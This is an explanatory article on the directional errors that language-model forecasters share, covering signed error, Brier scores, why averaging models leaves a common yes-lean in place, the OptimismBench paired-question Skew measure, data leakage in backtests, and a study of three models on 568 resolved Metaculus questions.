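# Directional errors that language-model forecasters share

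## How resolved questions reveal a shared error

Language models can put a probability on almost any future event that a user describes, from an interest-rate decision to the launch of a phone. Forecasting platforms, companies and researchers now collect such probabilities in bulk, and the best systems have become good at producing them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. (The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison leans on extrapolation.)

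A language model can have good average accuracy and still err mostly in one direction. It may put too much probability on yes answers, on change or on rare events, and several models may do so on the same questions. Averaging the forecasts of four such models leaves almost all of the shared error in place and gives the false impression that four independent sources agree. People can detect the shared error only by comparing many forecasts with what happened after the questions resolve.

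### Questions, errors and scores

A binary question is about a future event and has a yes-or-no answer. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) lists some from a forecasting tournament, including whether Haley Stevens would announce a run for the US Senate from Michigan before May 1, 2025 (she did) and whether Discord would announce plans for a stock-market listing before July 1, 2025 (it did not). Resolving a question means settling it once the outcome is clear, as 1 for yes or 0 for no.

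The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.30 therefore has a signed error of +0.30 if the event does not happen and −0.70 if it does, and neither error alone shows a fault in the forecast. If such events happen three times in ten, the errors average to zero: 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.70 = 0. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) calls the average signed error over many questions the directional bias and tests whether it differs from zero by more than chance explains. When 30% of the events happen, the errors of someone who always forecasts 0.30 have a standard deviation of about 0.46, so chance alone typically moves the average by 0.05 over 100 questions and by 0.08 over 31.

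All forecasters face the same outcomes, so their errors on resolved questions are correlated to some degree even if the forecasters are perfect. When a 30% event happens, for example, everyone who said 0.30 has an error of −0.70. A high correlation between two models' errors therefore does not prove a common fault. Errors that lean in the same direction on average, over many unrelated questions, are stronger evidence of one.

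The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over questions. Lower is better, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Squaring removes the sign of each error. The Brier score equals the square of the average signed error plus the variance of the errors, so a uniform lean of +0.10 adds only 0.01, though it would triple an estimate of a 5% risk. Brier scores also can't be compared across question sets with different base rates, meaning different shares of questions that resolve yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone who knows only the base rate *b*, and always forecasts it, can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.21 when 30% of questions resolve yes and 0.16 when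 20% do, with no difference in skill.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events then happen. The usual check sorts forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of questions that resolved yes. A plot of the bins shows whether forecasts were too high or too low, which the Brier score does not. Calibration is still a weak test of knowledge. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who knows nothing about the 100 cardinals in a conclave and gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their average signed error is exactly zero.

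### Metaculus and ForecastBench

Two sources of questions recur throughout this research. One is Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin founded in 2015, according to Spiro. Its users give probabilities on carefully specified questions, and the platform combines them into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Each question was open to the bots for an hour and a half, and the organisers hid the human professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

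ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. According to Karger and colleagues, the organisers release 1,000 questions every two weeks, and nobody yet knows the answers. Market questions come from Metaculus and similar sites, including betting markets such as Polymarket. Dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, come from templates and public databases. Their dates range from a week to ten years away.

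Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench's organisers score a forecast by its distance from the human crowd's latest forecast, so some early scores measure disagreement with people rather than accuracy about events. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far skew toward short horizons and dataset questions. The leaderboard now uses a Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0 to 100% on which an uninformed guess gets 50%. Like the Brier score it is based on, the index doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

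### What averaging removes and what it leaves

If ten forecasters each miss the right probability by about 0.20, some too high and some too low, and their errors are unconnected, many of the errors cancel. Their average typically misses by 0.20/√10, or about 0.06. With a hundred forecasters, it typically misses by 0.02. But if 0.10 were added to every forecast, the average would be off by about 0.10 whether there were a hundred forecasters or a million.

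The general result has three terms, which *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) names as bias, variance and covariance. For *N* forecasters,

expected squared error of the average = (average bias)² + (1/*N*) × average variance + (1 − 1/*N*) × average covariance.

As *N* grows, the variance term shrinks toward zero. The squared bias doesn't change, and the covariance, which is large when forecasters miss on the same questions, keeps nearly its full weight. A shared error can appear in either the squared bias or the covariance. It also lowers the effective number of forecasters, which is the number of independent forecasters that would do as well as the group.

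An older identity works on a single question and needs no assumption about independence. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it in 1994 for groups of neural networks, and Aitchison and colleagues write it out for binary forecasts:

squared error of the average = members' mean squared error − members' spread.

The spread is the members' mean squared distance from the group average. The identity follows from the fact that each member's error equals its distance from the group average plus the group average's error. When both sides are squared and averaged over the members, the cross term drops out because distances from an average sum to zero. This leaves the identity with its terms rearranged.

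If three models give 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 to an event that does not happen, their squared errors are 0.1600, 0.2025 and 0.2500, with a mean of 0.2042. Their average forecast is 0.45, and the spread around it is (0.0025 + 0 + 0.0025)/3 = 0.0017. The squared error of the average is 0.2042 − 0.0017 = 0.2025, which equals 0.45². Averaging the three forecasts therefore removes less than 1% of the error. Three other models that give 0.00, 0.35 and 0.70 have the same mean squared error, but their spread is 0.0817, so the squared error of their average is only 0.1225.

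The spread is useful because anyone can compute it before the question resolves, but the identity does not justify treating a small spread as a sign of accuracy. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a strongly biased group will show little disagreement, and that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. Aitchison and colleagues found that many leading language models make highly correlated predictions, as the first trio does.

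The arithmetic mean of a group's forecasts always has a squared error no higher than the members' average squared error. Many forecasting teams, including those that Metaculus assembles from bots, instead use the median, which has no such guarantee. If three models forecast 0, 0.60 and 0.60 and the event does not happen, the median's squared error is 0.36, while the models' average squared error is 0.24. One advantage of the median is that a single extreme forecast has little effect on it, but it does not protect against an error that most of the group shares.

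### Three causes of a positive average error

An average signed error above zero means that the forecasters' average probability was higher than the share of events that happened. At least three different tendencies produce this error.

A yes-lean, or acquiescence, is a tendency to give too much probability to the event a question names. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) takes the term "acquiescence" from questionnaire research, where some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

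Hedging means keeping forecasts nearer 50% than the evidence supports. It can make forecasts too high on average without any preference for yes. If a forecaster says 50% on each of 100 questions and 30 resolve yes, the signed error is +0.50 on the 70 that resolve no and −0.50 on the other 30, for an average of +0.20. If the forecasts are instead right on average and each is then moved halfway to 50%, the average signed error on the same questions is +0.10.

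The remaining cause is a mistaken belief that things change faster than they do. Question writers mostly ask whether something will change, such as whether a minister will resign or a price will pass a threshold. Yes usually means change, so a forecaster who overestimates the chance of change will also overestimate the chance of yes. Metaculus guards against this by instructing its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

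The average signed error that hedging produces depends on the mix of answers, and most questions resolve no. On Metaculus's main feed, about 70% do. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, 67% of the binary questions resolved no, and Metaculus reports that 80% did in the second quarter of 2025. A bot that always answered 50% would have had an average signed error of +0.30 in the earlier tournament and +0.17 in the later one, which could be mistaken for progress. Automatically generated questions also resolve no more often than yes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes 1,499 such questions, of which 29.1% resolved yes.

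If a model has an average signed error of +0.12 on ordinary tournament questions, we can infer very little about the cause, because hedging alone could produce the entire error.

### Designs that separate the causes

Researchers have three main ways of telling these habits apart. Each habit leaves a different trace in each design:

| Cause | Set with about half yes | Question plus its reverse | Known probabilities |
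|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-lean | Average error above zero | Sum above 100% | Too high for likely and unlikely events |
| Hedging | Average error near zero | Sum of 100% | Too high below 50%, too low above it |
| Overestimating change | Above zero, if yes means change | Sum of 100% | Too high where the event is a change |

The simplest design is a balanced question set, in which about half the questions resolve yes. In the tournament that Schoenegger and colleagues used, 14 of 31 questions resolved yes. A constant forecast of 50% would have produced an average signed error of only +0.05, so hedging toward 50% cannot explain an average error much larger than that. However, a forecaster that hedges heavily can still average zero signed error on a balanced set, and only the calibration bins would show the hedging.

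Asking the same question in reverse goes after the yes-lean directly. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, ask a model for the probability that something succeeds and, separately, for the probability that it fails. The two answers should sum to 100. Their measure, which they call Skew, is the success estimate minus what the failure estimate implies:

Skew = success − (100 − failure).

A model that gives 60 to passing an exam and 50 to not passing it has a Skew of +10. A model that gives 50 to both has a Skew of zero, and so does a more confident model that gives 95 and 5, because each pair adds up to 100.

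Skew measures a yes-lean, which is over-claiming for whichever event the wording names. Cho and Koshiyama read a positive Skew as optimism, but the algebra alone does not support that reading, because Skew is the sum of the two answers minus 100 and stays the same if the success and failure estimates trade places. Their opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15, which counts as pessimism under their labels. Their scenarios are also invented and never resolve, so a gap shows that the two answers conflict but not which of them is wrong.

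Researchers can measure an event's true probability in a simulated world, which they can't do for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) runs a city-building game, a strategy game or a disease model up to a chosen moment and produces a report on its state. A language model reads the report and forecasts what will happen next. The researchers then restart the simulation from the same moment, typically 1,000 times, each time with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event occurs is its probability, *q*, and the error of a forecast *f* is its distance from *q* rather than from 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.30 for an event with *q* = 0.30 is therefore correct, whatever happens in any one replay. With 1,000 replays, the sampling error in *q* is at most about 0.016.

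This removes the luck that all forecasters share on real questions, and it lets researchers examine likely and unlikely events separately. But a forecaster who cannot tell from the report which events are likely will sensibly keep its answers close together, and those answers look much like hedging when sorted by *q*. Lee and colleagues caution that a plot sorted by true probability does not measure calibration.

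### What can spoil the evidence

All of this assumes that the model is forecasting. Because waiting for events is slow, researchers often backtest models, which means testing them on questions that have already resolved, and later information can then leak in. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through the inputs, such as a news article from after the forecast date, from leakage through training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives a clear example of the second kind. A model that reads a US central-bank statement from 2021 may not need to infer that inflation is about to rise, because its training text included commentary from 2022.

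Restricting search results by date does not reliably keep out later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology ranked prominently, probably because of what people came to care about in 2020. Stated training cutoffs are also imprecise. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no record of a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model produced the correct date, November 15. The researchers could not rule out an informed guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using the model's release date as the limit.

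Leakage can make a measured directional bias too large as well as too small. Spiro argues that it can only make the bias too small, because it pulls forecasts toward the right answer. That would follow if models recalled yes and no outcomes equally well, but they probably don't, since newspapers report resignations and seldom report that a minister stayed another month. Suppose a model forecasts 0.30 on every question in a set where 30% resolve yes, so its average signed error is zero. If it then recalls every event that happened and nothing else changes, its errors on the yes questions vanish, its errors of +0.30 on the no questions remain, and the average rises to +0.21 even though the model has become more accurate. As a safeguard, Spiro repeats the analysis without questions on which all three tested models were both extremely confident and right. This is a sensible check, but it discards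 easy questions along with remembered ones.

The choice of questions can bias the results too. Some researchers generate questions from news articles after the fact, and Paleka and colleagues object that news coverage over-represents events that occurred. The questions can also be too specific for anyone to have thought of beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street. Adding altered versions with the opposite answer balances the yes and no answers but doesn't make the questions more natural.

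Questions that resolve early can also bias a sample. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve yes in any year, but it can hardly resolve no until the deadline. A researcher who gathers everything that resolved by 2024 will therefore include the early yeses and miss the later noes. Paleka and colleagues found that early resolution had made forecasting unnecessary for at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues (2024) and at least 10% of those in Tao and colleagues (2025). If a tenth of a sample consists of early yeses to which a forecaster reasonably gave 0.30, they lower the average signed error (forecast minus outcome) by 0.07, which is enough to hide a real lean toward yes. Questions about survival can have the opposite effect, because a death resolves them early as no. This happened with a question on whether Queen Elizabeth would reach 100.

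Mistaken resolutions matter less. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for one automated method. If 30% of the questions in a set resolve yes, randomly misresolving 3% of them would shift the average signed error by about −0.01.

Questions that depend on the same event are a more serious problem, because they make a sample look bigger than it is. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the 2024 US presidential election, which affected many political and economic questions about 2025. Suppose 40 questions in a set of 100 would resolve yes under one winner and no under the other, and a forecaster who rightly thinks the race is even gives each of them 0.50. If the other candidate wins, those 40 questions add +0.20 to the average signed error of the whole set. A standard significance test, which treats the 100 questions as independent, would indicate a bias. Several models with the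 same view of the race would all show this apparent bias, and it would look like a shared error. Metaculus gives some related questions in its bot tournaments less weight for this reason. Weighting cannot help when an event on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly every question, so for that case Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating the test over separate periods, with a new forecast date each time.

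## The lean toward yes: a twelve-model crowd and a paired-question test

An early sign that language-model forecasters lean toward yes came from a study by Schoenegger and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a crowd of models would forecast better than one, as crowds of people usually do. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had earlier been tested in a forecasting tournament and had not done significantly better than someone who says 50% every time.

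### Twelve models and 925 people

The researchers took 31 binary questions from a public Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, and put each one to twelve models within 48 hours of its opening. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 to small open models from Mistral in France and Alibaba in China. Some shared an underlying model, since GPT-4 was tested with and without web search, and Google's PaLM 2 was tested both directly and through the Bard chatbot. The prompt told each model to act as a superforecaster, weigh the reasons on both sides, consider base rates and give a number from 0 to 100. The researchers put every question to every model three times and got 1,007 answers, with another 109 lost to refusals and technical faults. Nobody knew the outcomes when the models answered, so the models cannot have remembered them.

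The crowd's forecast on each question was the median of the models' answers. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, significantly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The median forecast of the people in the tournament, 925 of whom had made at least one prediction, scored 0.19. With so few questions, the researchers could establish only that the two crowds' scores were within about 0.08 of each other. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that the people were "educated, reasonably numerate adults" and not elite forecasters. Three of the twelve models scored better than the model crowd, and GPT-4 was the best at 0.15.

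The models' forecasts averaged 57.35%, with a median of 60%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved yes. The average signed error was therefore about +12 points. Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that this might be a machine equivalent of acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect in people is around 10%.

Hedging cannot explain an error of that size, because even a constant forecast of 50% would have an average error of only +5 points on a question set this close to balanced.

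The possibility that the models overestimate change is harder to rule out. Most of the questions asked whether something new would happen, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 or Donald Trump would spend an hour in a jail cell. In a few, yes meant that things would stay as they were, such as Mike Johnson remaining Speaker of the US House or the Conservatives holding their seat in Mid Bedfordshire. Models that lean toward yes should overrate both kinds of event, while models that overestimate change should overrate only the new ones. The test had too few questions about continuity to distinguish between these explanations.

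### How much 31 questions can establish

The study's figures give a *t* value of about 11 for the difference between the average forecast and 50%, although the published value is 86.20. The forecasts averaged 57.35%, with a standard deviation of 20.93 points. For 1,007 independent forecasts, the standard error is 20.93/√1007, or 0.66 points, so the average was about 11 standard errors above 50%. Comparing 57.35 with 0.5 instead of 50 gives the published value, so someone probably mixed up a percentage and a proportion.

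Even the corrected value overstates the evidence, because it treats 1,007 answers to 31 questions as 1,007 independent observations. An average forecast of 57% should also be compared with the share of events that happened rather than with 50%, because it is too high only if that share is below 57%.

A fairer test compares forecasts with outcomes and counts each question once. The crowd's Brier score of 0.20 is the square of the average error, about 0.015, plus the variance of the errors, about 0.185. That variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.43 per question and a standard error of about 0.08 over 31 questions. The average error of +0.12 is therefore about one and a half standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.04 to +0.28. These figures are approximate because they combine the average of all the forecasts with the Brier score of the medians. An average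 forecast of 57% implies about 18 yes resolutions, so four more than the 14 that occurred would have removed the lean.

The questions also overlapped. About a quarter were about Israel's war with Hamas or its consequences, including whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza, whether the November truce would be extended and whether a shipping company would return to the Red Sea. Two more were about air pollution in Delhi. The effective number of questions was therefore below 31, and the true interval is wider still. The study gives reason to suspect a lean toward yes, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

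In the preprint, Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that taking the median had counteracted the models' acquiescence. They left this claim out of the published version, and the data do not support it. In the published calibration analysis, the crowd as a whole also gave events higher probabilities than their frequency justified.

In the study's second experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own forecasts, and both models became more accurate. A plain average of each model's original forecast and the human median was more accurate still. The human forecasters had the advantage of time, though, because the researchers waited until Metaculus had revealed the human medians.

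### Agreeing and disagreeing with the same statement

Forecasting questions don't detect acquiescence well, because a high forecast may reflect what the model expects. Braun tested for acquiescence directly by rewording questions about the same text. In the neutral version, a model chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a clause in a contract. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. Five models answered questions from nine tasks, all on legal documents, in English, German and Polish.

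In English, all five models endorsed the first option less often when endorsing it meant answering yes. GPT-4o chose it for 2,129 of 3,394 items in the neutral version but answered yes to only 1,249 of the direct questions. Braun concluded that the models had a bias toward the word "no", whether it signalled agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The conclusion is doubtful for the questions about disagreement. Answering no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" implies that the clause is valid, so the number of noes should match the number of times the model chose "valid" in the neutral version. Braun instead compared it with the number of times the model chose the other option. Under the correct comparison, all five models gave too few noes. GPT-4o gave 1,476, when consistency required 2,129.

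Braun's counts also allow a test of the yes-lean itself. A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?", so its yeses to the two questions should add up to the number of items, 3,394. The totals were 4,414 for Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, 4,283 for the smaller Llama 3.1-8B, 4,076 for Mistral Small, 4,346 for Google's Gemma 2 and 3,335 for GPT-4o. The first four models therefore answered yes to both questions more often than no to both, by a margin of 20% to 30% of the items, while GPT-4o was close to even. These were one-word verdicts on legal texts, not probabilities of future events, but they show how much the apparent direction of a lean depends on the comparison.

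### Sixteen models asked for success and failure

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) had already used the same kind of pairing on forecasts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 175 forecasting questions and their negations, and the test measured the size of the gap between the two answers but not its direction. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models' probabilities break the rules of probability theory in systematic ways that resemble people's.

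OptimismBench, published by Cho and Koshiyama in July 2026, measures the direction of models' errors. It uses 60 short scenarios about ordinary uncertain situations. In one, a clothing shop considers selling online. In another, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but finds some topics less familiar than others. A model gives the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, the probability that the student does not. Skew is the sum of the two answers minus 100, and a model's score is its average Skew over the scenarios. Most models answered each question ten times.

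The test covered sixteen models from eight companies. Fourteen had a positive Skew, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the only negative scores, −5.1 and −7.7. The 95% intervals extend about two or three points on either side, so every score differs from zero by more than chance explains.

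Scores were also stable in the models that Cho and Koshiyama checked, changing little with the instructions, the randomness of the answers or the person in the scenario (a stranger, "you" or a friend). In a wider comparison of seventeen models in six languages, scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages.

The test also included 15 control items that stated the probability or made it easy to calculate, such as one about a university that admits 25% of its applicants. Every model gave matching answers on these items, so the Skew was zero. Evidently the models can subtract from 100 and do not add points to every event that a question names. The gap appears only when they have to estimate. However, the control is easy to pass, since a model can copy a number from the text.

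### What a positive Skew means

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew "optimism", but an optimistic forecaster whose probabilities are coherent scores zero. In the start-up example in their abstract, the model thinks success is far more likely than failure, yet the Skew is −15.

Cho and Koshiyama do not return to the start-up in the full text, but they score a pair of questions with the same structure, about a student taking an exam. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. They describe this response, which has a Skew of −8, as pessimistic, though most people would call a forecaster fairly hopeful for rating passing more than three times as likely as failing.

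The averages that they give for six models make the difficulty plainer:

| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
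| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

The scores come from a smaller run and differ slightly from the main results. Three of the five models with a positive Skew rated failure as more likely than success. Gemini Pro 3.1 counts as an optimist and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a pessimist, yet Gemini Pro leaned further toward failure. The two differ in that Gemini Pro's answers add up to more than 100 and Sonnet's to less.

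Cho and Koshiyama recognise this in one case, where they describe GPT-5.4-mini's score as joint inflation of both probabilities rather than directional optimism. Elsewhere they write that the paired design separates optimism from acquiescence, but it cannot, since both could produce the same sum. A yes-lean is the more direct reading of a positive score. The last column of the table does not measure optimism either, because nobody knows how likely these imaginary students and shopkeepers are to succeed. Sonnet's failure estimates are near 50, but without knowing the true probabilities there is no basis for calling them "near-accurate".

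The example questions about success are affirmative ("passes the exam"), while those about failure contain a "not", so a model could also have a Skew just because it handles negation badly. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured the same sum on questions that asked which of three labels fits a text. Exactly one label applies, so the average probability should be one third for "the label is X" and two thirds for "the label is not X". Comparing the model's averages with these values shows which of the two answers is off, which Skew alone cannot show.

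Li and colleagues found that two systems can have the same lean for different reasons. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, gave pairs that summed to 5.4 points too much, mostly because it overrated the affirmative statements. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, had the same excess when it wrote out its probabilities, but mostly because it overrated the statements with "not". When they used the probability that Qwen assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer, its pairs summed to 26.4 points too little. Changing how probabilities are extracted from a model can therefore reverse the direction of its lean.

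Two more questions per scenario would help separate these effects in OptimismBench. In the student scenario, a model could also give the probability that the student fails and the probability that the student does not fail. If the word "not" caused the gap, the gap would follow the negated wording, which describes failure in the original questions and success in the new ones.

The yes-lean in probabilities also does not extend to every kind of rating. In a small pilot with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six of the seven models gave pairs of ratings that summed to less than 100, and GPT-5.4's score fell to −37.4. This is evidence against a general habit of giving a high number to whatever a question names. It is not evidence of incoherence, because the ratings need not add up to 100; a cautious adviser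 may dislike both courses.

### Training and warnings

A base model is trained only to continue text. Companies turn it into a chat model through post-training, which is further training on instructions, examples and ratings of its answers. Cho and Koshiyama compared the base and chat versions of eleven models to see whether post-training changes the Skew.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
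|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Post-training raised the Skew of all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points and lowered that of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16. The base and post-trained versions of a model share their design and original training, so this is good evidence that post-training can change the lean a lot. Five of the eleven base models, including three of the four Llamas, had a negative Skew, which counts against the idea that models simply absorb a fixed yes-lean from human writing.

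The comparison has weaknesses. Base models often fail to answer in the required format, and only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were usable, as were 11% of those from Mistral's base model. The models in a family also share a developer and much of their training method, so five Qwen pairs are not five independent trials.

Cho and Koshiyama write that post-training sets the sign of the bias and that Qwen's post-training compresses it, but these results do not fully support those claims. Two of the five Qwen models were further from zero after post-training than before. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-235B, which is also post-trained, scored +11.2 in the main test. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Meta rewarded helpfulness more heavily and Alibaba truthfulness, but they did not test this.

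Instructions may also shift the lean. Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 in its instructions that AI systems often overestimate positive outcomes and underestimate negative ones, and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They conclude that the warning removed about a third of the model's Skew of +10.0.

That comparison mixes two quantities. Skew depends on the sum of the success and failure estimates, and the warning told the model to lower one and raise the other. A model that followed it perfectly, moving from 60 and 50 to 55 and 55, would have the same Skew as before. The starting figure is also puzzling, because an average of 49.5 over both kinds of question would mean a Skew of −1, not +10. The experiment shows that a warning moves GPT-5.4's estimates by a few points, but not how much of the yes-lean it removes. A better-aimed warning would mention the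 tendency to overrate whichever event the question names.

### From incoherence to inaccuracy

Because the scenarios in OptimismBench never resolve, nobody can say whether a model with a Skew of zero is any more accurate than the others. It could earn that score by answering 50 every time. (The published scores exclude answers of exactly 50, but including them changes no model's score by more than 1.3 points.)

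*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports that forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. But the strongest correlations it highlights involved conditional probabilities. And a correlation across forecasters may only mean that more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with web search, 1,587 resolved questions from ForecastBench, and then the same questions in negated form. A coherent forecaster would get the same Brier score on both sets, because flipping both the forecast and the outcome leaves the error the same size. GPT-5.1 did worse on the negations, scoring 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the originals.

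The two forecasts in a pair typically summed to about 22 points more or less than 100%, but much of this gap was random variation between runs. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of each question, the mean squared gap fell by 76%, from 0.0468 to 0.0112. They measured the size of the gaps and not their direction, but the two figures limit how large any yes-lean could be. Averaging ten independent runs cuts random variance to a tenth, so about 0.040 of the original 0.047 was noise and 0.007 was persistent. The average lean cannot exceed the square root of 0.007, about 0.085, so GPT-5.1's paired answers summed on average to no more than about 109%. GPT-5.1 could therefore have a yes-lean of about four points on each question, but not one as large as the Skew of the highest-scoring models in OptimismBench.

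Asking both ways also allows a simple correction, which is to average the first forecast with 100 minus the second. Answers of 60 and 50 become 55. If the lean adds the same amount to both answers, it cancels exactly. Yuan and colleagues tried a more general version that adjusts a group of related forecasts just enough to make them consistent. It improved their forecaster's Brier score by 2.8%, compared with 6.6% from averaging ten runs of the original question to reduce noise.

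Newer models may contradict themselves less. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on artificial problems with exact answers and found that they passed simple checks, such as whether probabilities sum to one, in almost every case. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent on the harder checks. These results may not extend to real forecasts, however, because the artificial problems supply all the relevant information. The Skew in OptimismBench also disappeared when the scenario stated the probability.

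### Models with the opposite lean

The lean toward yes is not universal. Cho and Koshiyama found negative scores for two of the sixteen models, both of them larger Anthropic models. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1, so the company that made a model does not reliably predict the direction of its bias. Their other results include more negative scores. The chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B scored −21.4 and −15.5, and Qwen3-32B scored slightly below zero in all six languages. Cho and Koshiyama do call directional bias universal, but they mean that every model's score differed from zero in one direction or the other.

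The models still share enough of the lean for it to matter to a consensus. Cho and Koshiyama attribute between 20% and 24% of the variation in Skew to the scenario, so some scenarios tend to produce larger gaps across models. Positive scores alone would not show this, because fourteen models could all lean toward yes but do so on different questions.

The average Skew of the sixteen models is +7.5. Divided evenly between the two questions, this excess is nearly 4 points on each, well below the 12-point error of the twelve-model crowd in 2023. Either the older models leaned toward yes much more strongly, or most of that error came from something else, such as chance or an exaggerated expectation of change. Positive signed errors on other resolved Metaculus questions are ambiguous in the same way.

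Averaging forecasts removes the lean toward yes only if some of the models lean toward no. A consensus of all sixteen models would still have a Skew of +7.5, whereas a consensus of just GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have a Skew of about +1.

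## Three companies' models on 568 resolved questions

A larger set of real questions can show whether the twelve-model crowd's positive average error was more than chance. In May 2026 Spiro published forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, 18 times as many as in the 2023 tournament. All three models were old by then, and none could search the news.

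### One number per question

The questions resolved between January 2019 and December 2025, and at least 20 people had forecast each one. Spiro gave every model the question's title and background description, asked for a single number between 0 and 1, and told it not to explain its reasoning. The prompt did not mention base rates or give a forecast date, so a model had no indication of whether to reason as of 2019 or 2025 unless the question text made the date clear.

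Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025, when training data could already have included many of the outcomes. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave a probability above 0.95 to an event that happened, or below 0.05 to one that did not. This filter flagged 154 of the 568 questions, or 27%.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
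| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 unflagged questions | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| Average signed error, all questions | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | – |

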